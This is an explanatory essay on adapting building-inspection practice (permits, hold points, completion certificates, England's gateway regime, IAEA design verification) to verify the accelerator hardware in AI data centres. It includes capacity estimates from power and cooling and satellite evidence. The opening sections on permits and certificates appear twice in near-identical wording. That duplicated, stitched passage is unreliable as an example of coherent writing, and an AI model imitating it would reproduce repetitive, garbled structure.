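# Inspecting AI data centres the way buildings are inspected: what it could and could not verify about installed hardware

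## How does building inspection work, and what would it mean to inspect an AI data centre the same way?

Building inspectors, working for a public authority or on its behalf, check construction work against a building code, the legal rules about how people may build. They visit during construction and again at the end. They can stop the work, withhold permission to use the building and, in the worst cases, start proceedings that end in demolition. An AI data centre is a building full of accelerators, the chips that carry out AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Building inspectors already visit data centres to check the fire exits, the wiring and the strength of the structure, but their job does not include counting the accelerators or finding out what the chips compute.

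Some governments and researchers want someone to do that counting. Published work on how to do it borrows mostly from arms control. No proposal seems to have worked out how the building-code model would apply to installed accelerators. Under that model, regulators set rules in advance, approve plans before work starts, inspect during and after construction, and penalise work that breaks the rules. For now the model is only an analogy, and how well it applies depends first on what building inspectors do and how far their approval can be relied on.

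### From permit to certificate of occupancy

Most American building codes are based on one model text, the International Building Code. It has no force until a state or city adopts it, and the first clause of the *2021 International Building Code* has a blank for the name of the jurisdiction. Its opening chapter, on administration, covers who enforces the code, when they inspect and what they may sign. Local governments often rewrite that chapter, and Massachusetts replaced it entirely. The order of events is still much the same from town to town, and the local versions are useful because they spell out details.

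A company that wants to build a data centre in an American town submits plans to the building department, which may be a single official or an agency with hundreds of employees. The department reviews the plans before construction and issues a permit that authorises the work, according to the International Code Council (ICC), which publishes the model code. Some places also require a site visit before construction starts. The City of Philadelphia, in *Inspections by permit type*, tells holders of commercial permits to review the site, the scope of the work and the schedule with an inspector, and not to start building until they have passed that inspection.

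Inspections then follow the order in which parts of the building are covered. The Virginia Administrative Code, in *Section 113 Inspections*, requires an inspection of the footing excavations and their steel reinforcement before the builder pours the concrete. Inspections of structural members and fasteners come later, then electrical, mechanical and plumbing systems, then insulation, in each case before the builder conceals them. The timing can be exact. The City of Pleasanton, California, wants its inspector to see a fire-rated wall after the wallboard is up but before anyone tapes and finishes the joints.

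Each of these is a hold point, a stage at which work must stop until an inspector has approved it, usually because the next stage will cover it up. Cupertino, also in California, requires the permit applicant to keep the work accessible and exposed until it is approved, and the city does not pay to remove anything in the way. If a Virginia inspector finds a defect, the builder gets written notice and must correct the defect and have it inspected again before covering it up.

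The last step is the final inspection, which in Virginia checks that earlier defects have been corrected and that all the work under the permit is compliant. The official may require the electricity to be on first. After the building passes, the owner gets a certificate of occupancy, the official permission to use it. South Prairie's *Section 111*, a small town's version of the model clause, bars anyone from using or occupying a building until the official has issued this certificate. The certificate is for a particular kind of use, so the clause also requires a new one before a building changes from one class of occupancy to another, such as from a warehouse to a nightclub.

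Public officials rely on others for some of these visits. In Virginia, a building official may accept reports from private inspectors who meet the department's written standards, and must consider them if the department cannot send its own inspector within two working days. Specialists known as special inspectors often check technical work such as structural welding. The owner normally hires them, and their reports go to the public official. For a library in Healdsburg, California, the Sonoma County Library's *Statement of Special Inspections* provides for interim reports to the building official and the responsible designer, and a final report before completion or the certificate of occupancy. In Massachusetts, *780 CMR*, from the Board of Building Regulations and Standards, also allows the official to bring in outside experts on unusual technical questions.

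Some inspection happens at the factory, before parts reach the site. Virginia's officials can accept a permanent label instead of a written report as evidence that a part was inspected where it was made, provided someone can substantiate what the label means. I expect this provision to matter a good deal for accelerators, because an inspector can't tell how a finished chip's circuits work by looking at it.

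## How does building inspection work, and what would it mean to inspect an AI data centre the same way?

In a building inspection, a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, checks construction work against a building code, the legal rules for how people may build. Inspectors visit during the work and again at the end. They can stop the work, withhold permission to use the building and, in the worst cases, start proceedings that end in demolition. An AI data centre is a building full of accelerators, the chips that carry out AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Building inspectors already visit data centres to check the fire exits, the wiring and the strength of the structure, but their job does not include counting the accelerators or finding out what they compute.

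Some governments and researchers want that counting done. Published work on how to do it borrows mostly from arms control. No proposal seems to have worked out a building-code model for installed accelerators, with rules set in advance, plans approved before work starts, inspections during and after construction, and penalties for violations. The model is therefore only an analogy, and how well it applies depends first on what building inspectors do and how much assurance their approval provides.

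### From permit to certificate of occupancy

Most American building codes start from one model text, the International Building Code. It has no force until a state or city adopts it, and the first clause of the *2021 International Building Code* has a blank for the jurisdiction's name. Its opening chapter, on administration, covers who enforces the code, when they inspect and what they may sign. Local governments often rewrite that chapter, and Massachusetts replaced it entirely with its own. The order of events is still much the same from town to town, and the local versions are useful because they spell out details.

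A company that wants to build a data centre in an American town submits plans to the building department, which may be a single official or an agency with hundreds of employees. According to the International Code Council (ICC), which publishes the model code, the department reviews the plans and issues a permit before construction begins. Some places also require a site inspection before work starts. In *Inspections by permit type*, the City of Philadelphia tells holders of commercial permits to review the site, the scope of work and the schedule with an inspector, and not to start building until they pass this inspection.

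Inspections then follow the order in which parts of the building are covered up. The Virginia Administrative Code, in *Section 113 Inspections*, requires an inspection of the footing excavations and their steel reinforcement before the concrete is poured. Inspectors must also see the structural members and fasteners, the electrical, mechanical and plumbing systems, and the insulation before the builder conceals them. The timing can be very exact, as in Pleasanton, California, where the city wants its inspector to see a fire-rated wall after the wallboard is up but before anyone tapes and finishes the joints.

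Each of these is a hold point, a stage at which work must stop until an inspector approves what has been built, usually because the next stage will cover it. In Cupertino, also in California, the permit applicant must keep the work accessible and exposed until it is approved, and the city does not pay to remove anything in the way. If a Virginia inspector finds a defect, the builder gets written notice and must correct the defect and pass a second inspection before doing anything that would hide it.

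The last step is the final inspection. In Virginia, the official checks that earlier defects have been corrected and that all work under the permit complies with the code, and may require the electricity to be on first. The owner then gets a certificate of occupancy, which is the official permission to use the building. South Prairie's *Section 111*, one town's version of the model clause, bars anyone from using or occupying a building until the official has issued this certificate. It also requires a new certificate to change the class of occupancy, for example from a warehouse to a nightclub.

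Private inspectors and specialists make some of these visits in place of public officials. In Virginia, a building official may accept reports from private inspectors who meet the department's written standards, and must consider them if the department cannot send its own inspector within two working days. Specialists known as special inspectors, whom the owner normally hires, often inspect technical work such as structural welding. The Sonoma County Library's *Statement of Special Inspections* for a library in Healdsburg, California, provides for interim reports to the building official and the responsible designer, and a final report before completion or the certificate of occupancy. In Massachusetts, the Board of Building Regulations and Standards' *780 CMR* also allows the official to bring in outside experts on unusual technical questions.

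Some parts are inspected at the factory, before they reach the site. Virginia's officials can accept a permanent label instead of a written report as proof of a factory inspection, provided someone can substantiate what the label means. This minor provision could become central for accelerators, because an inspector can't tell how a finished chip's circuits work by looking at it.

A building that has passed inspection can still be found in violation of the code. Under South Prairie's clause, issuing a certificate does not approve a violation, and Cupertino applies the same rule to each inspection. In Virginia, approval of the final inspection indicates that all the work under the permit complies, but the official may revoke an approval that was based on an error or incorrect information. The owner therefore has permission to use the building and a finding of compliance that stands until someone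 shows it to be wrong, but gains no right to keep a defect by hiding it from the inspector.

### England after Grenfell

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. A review by Dame Judith Hackitt followed, and then a much stricter system for what English law calls higher-risk buildings. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building Control Authority* (2023) defines these as buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high that either contain two or more dwellings or serve as hospitals or care homes. A data centre would fall outside that definition and go through ordinary building control, but the stricter system is still the better comparison because its designers no longer relied on the builder's assurances.

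A project has to pass three gateways: at the planning stage, before building work starts and at completion. The regulator describes the second and third as hold points. Developers cannot choose who checks their work, as the UK government's factsheet *Building control regime for higher-risk buildings (Gateways 2 and 3)* stated in 2022, before the system began.

*The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* give the regulator 12 weeks to decide on the plans and allow it to reject them solely for being too vague to judge. With the applicant's written consent, the regulator may instead approve the plans but add extra hold points for that project, where work cannot continue until it has approved a further document.

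Change control has no real equivalent in the American texts above. Once the regulator has approved the plans, the builder must log every departure from them, with the reason and an explanation of how the work will still comply. The client must notify the regulator before some changes, such as altering the number of openings in a wall for pipes or cables. Major changes, such as adding a storey or narrowing a staircase, must wait for a new approval, which can take six weeks.

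Before deciding on a completion certificate, the regulator must arrange an inspection of the finished work and satisfy itself that the documents are complete and accurate. The developer submits drawings of the building as built, evidence of how it managed each change, and a digital record of the building's compliance, which the Building Safety Regulator's *Gateway Three* calls the "golden thread". The regulator can also require a builder to lay work open at any time. The certificate is "evidence (but not conclusive evidence)" of compliance, and under the 2023 regulations it must carry a statement of this.

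The English system puts more weight than the American one on records that connect the approved plan to the finished building. Such records may be the more useful part of inspection for a data centre, because operators add, move and replace equipment for as long as the site runs, and the approved plan and any inspection done at opening will soon be out of date.

### The parts of an AI data centre

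The outermost part is the shell, a large and usually plain building with wide open halls. Transformers bring the electricity down from grid voltage, switchgear distributes it, and batteries and generators take over when the grid fails. The most important figure for computing is IT power, the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other building loads. Almost all of that electricity becomes heat. Fans remove the heat in air, or pumps remove it in liquid that runs through metal plates on top of the chips. Equipment outside the halls then releases it.

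The halls contain rows of racks, which are metal cabinets about two metres tall. Servers, the individual computers, slide into the racks like drawers. A common design of the early 2020s has eight accelerators in a server, alongside ordinary processors, memory and storage. Newer designs treat the whole rack as one machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, has 72 accelerators in a rack that draws roughly 120 kilowatts. At that rate, 100 megawatts of IT power would supply about 830 racks, or 60,000 accelerators, if nothing else drew on it. An inspector walking down the aisle would see hardly any of the accelerators, because each one sits under a cooling plate or a block of metal fins, inside a closed server in a full rack.

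A network joins all this together. Very fast links connect accelerators into pods, and slower links connect the pods to each other. The difference in speed matters because training a large model requires thousands of accelerators to exchange results constantly. The software on top runs in layers, starting with firmware (low-level code stored on the devices themselves), then drivers and operating systems, then programs that assign work, and finally the work itself, which may be training (producing a model) or inference (running a finished model to answer requests).

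Building inspectors deal with the first few of these parts. The purpose clause of the International Building Code covers structural strength, exits, sanitation, ventilation, energy conservation and fire protection, and computing equipment matters only where it affects one of those. Most of that equipment arrives during fit-out, the installation of equipment inside a finished building shell, and operators often fill a site hall by hall over months or years. A code for accelerators would have to cover mainly what the present codes leave out.

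Applied to that stage, the sequence might begin with the operator submitting a declared inventory instead of architectural plans, listing the type, serial number and position of each accelerator on the site. A permit would then allow installation to begin. Work would pause at hold points before technicians close up the servers or switch on a hall. The final inspection would compare the racks with the list, and permission to run workloads would take the place of the certificate of occupancy. The English change rules carry over quite naturally. The operator would log the replacement of a failed accelerator with an identical one, notify the authority before moving racks, and apply for approval before adding a hall or rewiring the pods.

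### What there would be to check

One of the three main reasons to inspect AI data centres this way is export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, under rules it has revised several times, and a buyer's promise about where the chips will stay is more credible if someone can visit and check. Export officials call such a visit an end-use check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites a precedent in the arms trade, the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, whose officials check transactions before they grant a licence, before shipment and after delivery.

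Limits on computing power are another reason for inspection. Regulators use the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough proxy for how dangerous it could be. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The final reason is possible agreements between states to restrain AI development. Wasil and colleagues argue that nations are much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. If so, inspection would help get a treaty signed.

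An operator might make four kinds of statement under such rules, and some would be much easier for a visitor to check than others.

| Kind of claim | What it is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | How much computing the site could support | The hall can supply no more than 20 megawatts of IT power |
| Inventory | Which accelerators are there, how many, and whether they are genuine | The site holds 10,000 accelerators of one model, with these serial numbers |
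| Configuration | How the accelerators are linked and set up | No pod has more than 128 accelerators, and the links between pods are slow |
| Use | What the accelerators compute, and for whom | Nobody has trained a model above the legal limit here |

Rule-makers mostly care about use, while a visitor can most easily see capacity and inventory. Some arithmetic connects them. If a site has $n$ accelerators, each able to perform $p$ operations per second, and a training run keeps them busy for a time $t$ at a fraction $u$ of their full speed, the run takes

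$$C = n \cdot p \cdot u \cdot t$$

operations. Take 10,000 accelerators at $10^{15}$ operations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia chip from 2022, and let them run at 40% for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds. The total comes to about $10^{25}$, the European figure. A verified count of 10,000 therefore rules out a run of that size in a week. It does not rule one out over a month, and it cannot distinguish a month of training from a month of answering customers' questions. Half as many accelerators would simply need two months.

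The two most detailed surveys of AI verification both give inspectors a large role, but with somewhat different tasks. Wasil and colleagues list seven things for inspectors to check in a data centre: chip identifiers, to match against the declared inventory; logs of chip activity; total computing power; whether the chips are approved models; security measures; records of large training runs; and signs of tampering. Inspectors could visit periodically or at short notice, or stay on site permanently. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would have inspectors count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. They think this could start immediately, whereas most of the technical mechanisms in their report need years of research. They argue that physical access can often substitute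 for technology that is not ready.

Neither Wasil and colleagues nor Scher and Thiergart expect a visit alone to show how the chips are used. Wasil and colleagues note that inspections could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips kept activity logs, and they list doctoring those logs as a way to cheat. Scher and Thiergart would have a verifier re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that all sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Configuration gets less attention than one might expect. Wasil and colleagues mention a networking limit among the rules that a data centre might break, but wiring is not among their seven items. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else.

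Building inspection assumes that the permit holder is not trying to deceive the inspector, and that assumption may be the hardest part to carry over to AI data centres. In Virginia the permit holder tells the official when the work is ready for inspection and supplies the ladder, scaffolding and any test equipment. This is sensible when the usual problem is haste or ignorance. Wasil and colleagues, however, assume an opponent who is hiding something, and Scher and Thiergart assume the opponent is a state with ample resources. An inspector facing either could hardly rely on the operator's test equipment. A national regulator inspecting domestic companies would probably face something between the ordinary permit holder and these opponents. It would also have better access than an international inspector, who gets only the access the host country has agreed to. A Massachusetts building official,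 for example, may enter at reasonable times and can seek a warrant if the occupant refuses.

Existing buildings pose a further difficulty. When Massachusetts adopts a new code, it generally lets people continue to occupy lawful older buildings, because opening up all their walls for inspection would be impractical. A code for accelerators with the same leniency would exempt every chip installed before the rules took effect. Wasil and colleagues discuss this problem of "legacy hardware", which was made without any of the features that inspectors might want to rely on. Scher and Thiergart propose locating the chips at an initial point in time, through declarations and physical inspections, and monitoring them from then on. For accelerators already in their racks, that first inspection would take place without any hold points.

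## What do the building, its power supply and its cooling reveal about the computing inside?

An inspector can work out the maximum number of accelerators that could be running in a finished hall, even if every server is closed. The equipment that powers and cools them is too big to hide inside a rack, and most of it already needs a permit. The estimate is crude and gives no minimum, but it is easy to calculate and doesn't depend on the operator's declared inventory.

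### What inspectors already examine

Data centres differ from ordinary buildings in their electrical loads, water use, on-site generation, energy storage and waste heat, as McOsker explains in *Data Centers, the I‑Codes and a New Data Center Guideline* (2026). American building departments already look at most of this. A structural inspector checks that the floor can bear the racks. An electrical inspector compares cables and breakers with the load they will carry, and a mechanical inspector does much the same for the pipes and the chillers that cool the water. Fire officials look at sprinklers, smoke detectors, battery rooms and generators. Together they collect much of the information needed to estimate the site's computing capacity.

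Building inspectors' authority ends roughly where the rack connects to the building. A server normally arrives as a finished product with a safety listing, which means a laboratory such as UL has tested the design against a safety standard. Under the National Electrical Code, which American states adopt much as they adopt the building code, inspectors need not examine the factory wiring inside listed equipment except to look for damage or alterations. They check the label and the installation, and make sure the circuit can carry the load. The listing is evidence that the server won't start a fire, but it gives little information about which accelerators are inside. An operator who swaps a plug-in server for another that draws the same power generally doesn't need a permit.

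Prefabrication can prevent local inspectors from seeing inside whole data halls. Some data centres now come in modules that leave the factory with servers, switchgear and cooling already installed. About 39 American states let third-party inspectors approve such modules at the factory, according to Compute Law Blog's *Modular and prefabricated AI data center construction*, and local officials then inspect the foundations, utility connections and on-site assembly. A module may even count as equipment rather than a building if technicians service it through panels and never step inside.

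jasonagee's *The Compliance Gap*, a newsletter essay on these modules, warns operators that a UL listing covers the product and leaves the local official with full authority over the installation, including its exits and water supply. For an inspector trying to count accelerators, the problem is that the chips are already sealed inside the module when it is delivered. The inspector would have to start at the factory or have the power to open modules on arrival.

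Officials also assign every building to an occupancy group, which determines how large it may be and what exits and fire protection it needs. The 2024 edition of the International Building Code defines "data center" but does not put data centres in any group. McOsker reports that officials have used Group B (business), Group F-1 (moderate-hazard factories) and Group S-1 (moderate-hazard storage), since a data centre looks a bit like each of them. But *2024 Building Code Update* (2024), from the City of Knoxville, Tennessee, treats data processing as having moved from Group B to Group F in that edition because the work is now more automated.

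Proposal G38-25 would have settled the question by creating a new Group D for data centres. At the first hearing, a committee voted 11 to 2 to rewrite it so that data centres would go in F-1 instead. The members reasoned that data processing is an industrial function and that builders had already used F-1 successfully, according to the International Code Council's *2025 Report of the Committee Action Hearing (CAH1)* (2025).

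McOsker described G38-25 as pending in March 2026, but voting on the 2027 codes has since ended, as Building Safety Journal's *2024-2026 Group A and B Final Action Results Now Available* (2026) announced in July. The International Code Council's *2026 Final Public Comment Hearing Results* (2026) lists the proposals that members debated individually in April, and G38-25 is not among them. OBOA's *Public Comment Hearing Voter Cheat Sheet* explains that proposals without public comments go into a single block vote, with no debate, and that the result is final. Members therefore probably settled G38-25 in the block vote, most likely in its F-1 form.

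A data centre's occupancy group hardly matters for counting accelerators. The groups differ in their assumptions about fire and escape, and a hall of web servers would fall into the same group as a hall of accelerators, so an operator could convert one into the other without a new certificate of occupancy. The ICC is also preparing a guideline to help officials apply its codes to data centres. *ICC Guideline 12 Data Centers (G12)* lists electrical, mechanical, fire, structural and water provisions as its subjects, but not computing capacity.

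### From kilowatts to accelerators

Suppose an inspector knows the usable IT power $P$ and the rate $Q$ at which the cooling system can remove heat from the computing equipment, both in kilowatts. The equipment can't run for long above the lower of the two. Let $p$ be the power that one working accelerator needs, including its share of the server's processors, memory and fans and of the network. The largest number that can run at once is then

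$$N_{\max} = \frac{\min(P, Q)}{p}$$

Finding $P$ takes care because data centres often have duplicate transformers and cables so that one set can fail without interrupting service. Adding up every rating therefore overstates the power the operator plans to use. But an operator willing to risk an outage could draw on the spare set too, so an inspector who suspects cheating should probably include it.

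For a water-cooled hall, an inspector can measure the heat directly. Water that comes out warmer than it went in carries heat away at the rate

$$Q_{\text{now}} = \dot{m} \, c \, \Delta T$$

where $\dot{m}$ is the mass of water flowing per second, $c$ is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree (about 4.2 kilojoules) and $\Delta T$ is the rise in temperature. Removing 4,000 kilowatts with a rise of ten degrees takes about 95 litres of water a second. A flow meter and two thermometers on the main pipes would therefore show how much heat the water is removing today. The ratings of the chillers show how much it could remove at full capacity. Any heat that leaves through separate air-cooling units has to be added to both figures.

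The difficult value is $p$, because it depends on the accelerator model, which is one of the things the inspector is trying to find out.

### A worked example from Puyallup

A contractor was adding piping connections to the chilled-water system of a data centre in Puyallup, Washington, so that the system could support more cabinets. The permit description in the City of Puyallup's *Inspection Report* (2026) gives the cooling capacity as 3,880 kilowatts, or 97% of the system's design maximum of 4,000. Both are planning figures that the inspector didn't measure. The result of the visit on 13 January 2026 was "not ready" because the final electrical inspection was still outstanding.

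The plans included a schedule of server racks, so the city had some idea of how much equipment to expect. It had no reason to ask whether the racks would hold accelerators, and perhaps none do. The example shows only what an inspector could infer from a permit like this one.

The figures in the first row below assume that the electrical supply is sufficient and that all the cooling serves computing equipment. Nvidia's DGX H100 server, from the generation it launched in 2022, holds eight accelerators and draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per accelerator. The GB200 NVL72 rack, from the 2024 generation, works out at 1.67 kilowatts for each of its 72 accelerators. Network switches and storage outside the server or rack also need power, so the figures include a 10% allowance for them, which is only a guess.

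| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per accelerator, with its share of other equipment | 1.40 kW | 1.83 kW |
| Most that 3,880 kW of cooling can support | about 2,770 | about 2,120 |
| Most that 4,000 kW can support | about 2,850 | about 2,180 |
| Peak speed of one accelerator (operations per second, 16-bit) | $1.0 \times 10^{15}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Peak speed of the whole site at 3,880 kW | $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ | $5.3 \times 10^{18}$ |
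| Time to reach $10^{25}$ operations at 40% of peak speed | about 15 weeks | about 8 weeks |

Assuming the newer generation instead of the older one lowers the estimated number of accelerators by about a quarter and nearly doubles the estimated computing power. To set safe upper limits, an inspector should therefore assume an older, lower-power model when estimating the number of accelerators, and the most efficient model the operator could have obtained when estimating computing power.

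The building's power supply and cooling are a partial clue to the type of hardware inside. A rack of ordinary servers often draws about 10 kilowatts, and fans can cool it. A rack that draws 120 kilowatts needs liquid cooling and much heavier cables. Thick feeds and water pipes at every rack therefore make accelerators more likely, but they aren't proof, because conventional supercomputers can look much the same.

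The figures for $p$ also assume that accelerators run at their maximum rated power, but an operator trying to cheat could set them to run below it. The H100 itself is rated at up to 700 watts. Lowering that limit to 500 would reduce $p$ from 1.4 kilowatts to about 1.2, and the Puyallup cooling could then support roughly 3,230 accelerators. The site as a whole would be faster than before if each accelerator kept more than about 86% of its speed, which is plausible because chips are usually least efficient near their top speed. $N_{\max}$ is therefore a limit on accelerators running at full power, and an inspector who wants a stricter guarantee has to use the lowest power at which the chips would still be worth running.

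### Why the limit works in only one direction

A site may contain far fewer accelerators than it could run. A new building can have its full power supply and cooling months before the last servers arrive. A building may also be full of storage or ordinary servers. The chillers in a building like Puyallup's would be consistent with either 1,000 or 2,770 H100s.

The limit can also leave out accelerators that are present, because switched-off chips use no power and a storeroom could hold thousands of them. An inspector has to search the building for these and count them one by one, which is a separate statistical problem.

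The calculation is therefore better at refuting claims that are too high than claims that are too low. Suppose a buyer tells export officials that all 10,000 H100s it imported are running at full power in a building with 3,880 kilowatts of cooling. The officials can refute this without opening a rack, because more than 7,000 of the H100s must be idle, throttled or somewhere else. They could just as easily check that the building complies with a limit of 10,000 running accelerators per site. But if the operator declares 1,000, they can't tell from the building whether the true number is 2,000.

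Spare capacity makes the result less useful over time. At Puyallup, the planned work leaves the site 120 kilowatts below its design maximum, enough for about 85 more H100s. Any expansion well beyond that would need new chillers, which require permits and are hard to hide. Inspectors could more easily miss accelerators that replace other equipment. If accelerators used a third of the 3,880 kilowatts today, there would be about 920 H100s, and the operator could triple that number without adding chillers by replacing ordinary servers with accelerators. However, the new racks would probably need new pipes and heavier cables, and permits for that work would give an accelerator inspector a reason to return.

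### What an electricity meter adds

An inspector with a power meter can catch some declarations that are too low. If an operator declares 1,000 H100s, the chips and their share of other equipment should draw no more than about 1,400 kilowatts. If the meter on the computing equipment shows an average of 3,000 kilowatts, the operator has to explain the other 1,600, which could power over 1,100 more H100s. Ordinary servers might account for all of it, but then the operator should be able to show the inspector where they are.

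Wasil and colleagues suggest converting the total energy a data centre uses into an approximate number of operations. With the same figures as in the table, including the 40% rate, $10^{25}$ operations take about 9.7 gigawatt-hours on H100s and 5.1 on GB200s. A site that used only one gigawatt-hour in a year almost certainly did not train a model of that size by itself on either kind of chip. A simple record of consumption is enough to establish this limit on use, but it can't show that a site which used ten gigawatt-hours trained anything. Hourly changes in the load might indicate the type of work, but interpreting them is much harder than adding up the total.

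Wasil and colleagues think that coarse readings may catch only large violations, and that detecting smaller ones or individual training runs may need finer measurements. The factor of nearly two between Nvidia's generations supports their caution, because it would remain even with a perfect meter. The utility's meter for the whole site also includes cooling and lighting, so an inspector would have to estimate how much of the total goes to computing, or put a meter inside the building.

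Some of the data may become available without an inspection regime for accelerators. European Union rules add reporting duties on data centres' energy, water and computing use, according to the *Data Center Issue Brief* (2026) from BOMA, an American property trade association. Operators' reports would still need checking. One evasion Wasil and colleagues list is putting the data centre inside a power plant, where its consumption would be hard to separate from the plant's operations.

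### Checking permits and company statements from above

An operator can also openly bypass the utility's meter by generating electricity on site. xAI did this at Colossus, its AI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares the site's permits with pictures of it. In 2024 the authorities offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines, and in July it got approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12.

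The Federation calls the 35 turbines a clear violation of the permits. Outsiders exposed it with a photograph, and could have bought a satellite image instead. The episode shows the risk of relying on a single document to verify a limit on computing. Anyone who calculated the site's capacity from its grid connection alone would have left out all the turbines, and using the permitted number would still have left out 20.

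Images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, contradicted some of the builder's public statements. Khazna, a large data centre company in the region, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a site with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. An image from the day before supports this, showing disturbed earth and the outline of the site. Khazna also said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but in an image from 3 April even the foundations were unfinished. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". If it meant the metal supports visible in later images, they were only nearing completion in August. By then Khazna had moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

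The delay matters for export control because the United States decided in November 2025 to allow sales of advanced chips to the Emirates. Satellite images could easily refute a buyer's claim to have accelerators running in a hall without a roof. They can show that a building exists and roughly how far along it is, but they can't confirm its electrical capacity, planned at 100 megawatts, to any useful precision.

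There is some disagreement about how well outsiders can estimate a site's capacity. In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are difficult to determine from satellite images. The Federation agrees that ordinary images don't show the chips, but thinks broad estimates of capacity are possible.

Its evidence from Colossus is mixed. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 megawatts for one new substation. Another of about the same size later appeared in the images, and the guess that it was also 150 megawatts proved correct, but that guess relied on the utility's published figure. The research group Epoch AI uses a more general method. It counts the cooling towers and chillers outside a building and converts them into total power. For Colossus this gives between 200 and 500 megawatts,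 against a published figure of 300. The method depends on assumptions about equipment performance, since a picture doesn't show how fast a fan is turning. Some designs also keep their chillers indoors, where satellites can't see them.

Thermal images may eventually show whether a hall is working or idle, which a count of chillers cannot do. The company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can pick out heat sources 3.5 metres across, and the Federation expects the warmth of chillers and substations to be visible at that resolution.

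For now the uncertainty is large. The published figures for Colossus, 200,000 accelerators and 300 megawatts, work out to 1.5 kilowatts of site power per accelerator, close to the H100 figure in the table. At that rate, Epoch AI's range corresponds to 130,000 to 330,000 accelerators. An inspector allowed on site could read the rating plate on every chiller, transformer and turbine, which would remove much of that uncertainty.

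## What does inspection during construction show that a final inspection cannot, and how does it fail?

An inspector who estimates a site's capacity from its transformers and chillers has to find all of them and know what they supply. A buried cable to a room missing from the drawings would make the estimate wrong. Inspectors are unlikely to notice such a cable under a finished floor, so they should look for it before the concrete is poured.

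### Why the builder has to wait

At the hold point before a concrete pour, an inspector in Robbinsdale, Minnesota, must see the steel reinforcement and anything else the concrete will enclose, according to the city's *Required Inspections*. After the pour, a slab with half its steel missing looks just like a sound one. Engineers can still examine it with radar or drill out samples, but they will learn less than they would have from a few minutes looking at the exposed steel.

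Under rules like Cupertino's, a builder who covers work before it is inspected has to pay to uncover it. A builder who pours concrete a day early, for example, saves a day but may have to break up the slab.

The same threat is harder to carry out in a running data centre. If 10,000 accelerators earn $2 an hour each, shutting them down to open a floor costs the operator about $480,000 a day. An inspector would be under pressure to accept weaker evidence instead.

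Two inspections in the 2015 International Building Code, as summarised by the Utah State Board of Education, would be directly useful for finding hidden equipment. One covers concrete slabs and the work under floors, and the other covers the places where pipes and cables pass through fire-resistant walls. The code also lets the building official require further inspections to check compliance with any other law that the building department enforces. If a legislature gave the department a rule on accelerators to enforce, the department might therefore need no new power to make builders stop for an inspection.

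### What a hidden cluster would need

An operator hiding 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators inside a data centre it has declared would need 70 racks and about 9 megawatts, at the Puyallup example's figure of 1.83 kilowatts per accelerator. The other figures in the table assume 3.5 square metres of floor per rack, including aisles, and cooling water that warms by ten degrees and flows at 2.5 metres a second.

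| Need | Rough size | Best chance to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Floor space | 250 square metres, about a tennis court | Before partition walls go up, or later by comparing inside and outside measurements |
| Electricity | At 11,000 volts, three cables about as thick as a wrist | Before the builder fills the trenches and closes the cable ducts |
| Cooling | 220 litres of water a second, in two pipes about a third of a metre wide | Before the builder fills the trenches and closes the ceilings |
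| Data | One fibre-optic cable, thinner than a finger | Possibly never, since the operator can pull it through an empty conduit later |

On a site with 100 megawatts of IT power, neither the hidden room nor its electricity use would stand out. Its cooling pipes would be much harder to explain. An operator could avoid burying pipes by putting chillers right beside the room, but outdoor chillers show up in satellite images. I therefore expect an inspector would learn more from looking in open trenches than from searching for false walls.

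Fibre is the hardest to control. The inspector would have to record where every conduit starts and ends, and require sealed caps on the unused ones. Builders leave spare conduits for legitimate reasons, so an empty one does not prove wrongdoing.

### How nuclear inspectors do it

The closest practice in arms control is design information verification, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear plants match their declared designs. Under the usual agreements, a state must send the agency preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build or authorise a plant. Inspectors visit during construction and throughout the rest of the plant's life.

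The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* (2019) covers plants that separate plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel, which are some of the most complicated sites. Inspectors there photograph the concrete pours for foundations, walls and ceilings. They measure rooms, trace pipes and record the openings in containment walls. They can ask to enter the shielded cells before the builder closes them permanently, and then seal the entrances. If engineers need to go back in, an inspector can watch the work and renew the seals.

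Checking a whole plant this way would take too many people and disrupt the builder too much. The IAEA samples the less important structures at random and chooses a different set of checks for each visit, so a builder who wanted to hide a pipe could not be sure which trench the inspectors would ask to see.

*Design Information Verification for Nuclear Safeguards* (Bean, Metcalf and Durst, 2009) reports on a workshop at Idaho National Laboratory that reviewed the practice. It lists, among the things to verify, the absence of undeclared space in basements, sub-basements and pipe trenches. Inspectors worked mostly with tape measures, drawings and their own eyes. The agency also had three laser scanners that could detect changes of a few millimetres since an earlier scan, but workshop participants guessed that only about 30 trained users remained among some 250 inspectors.

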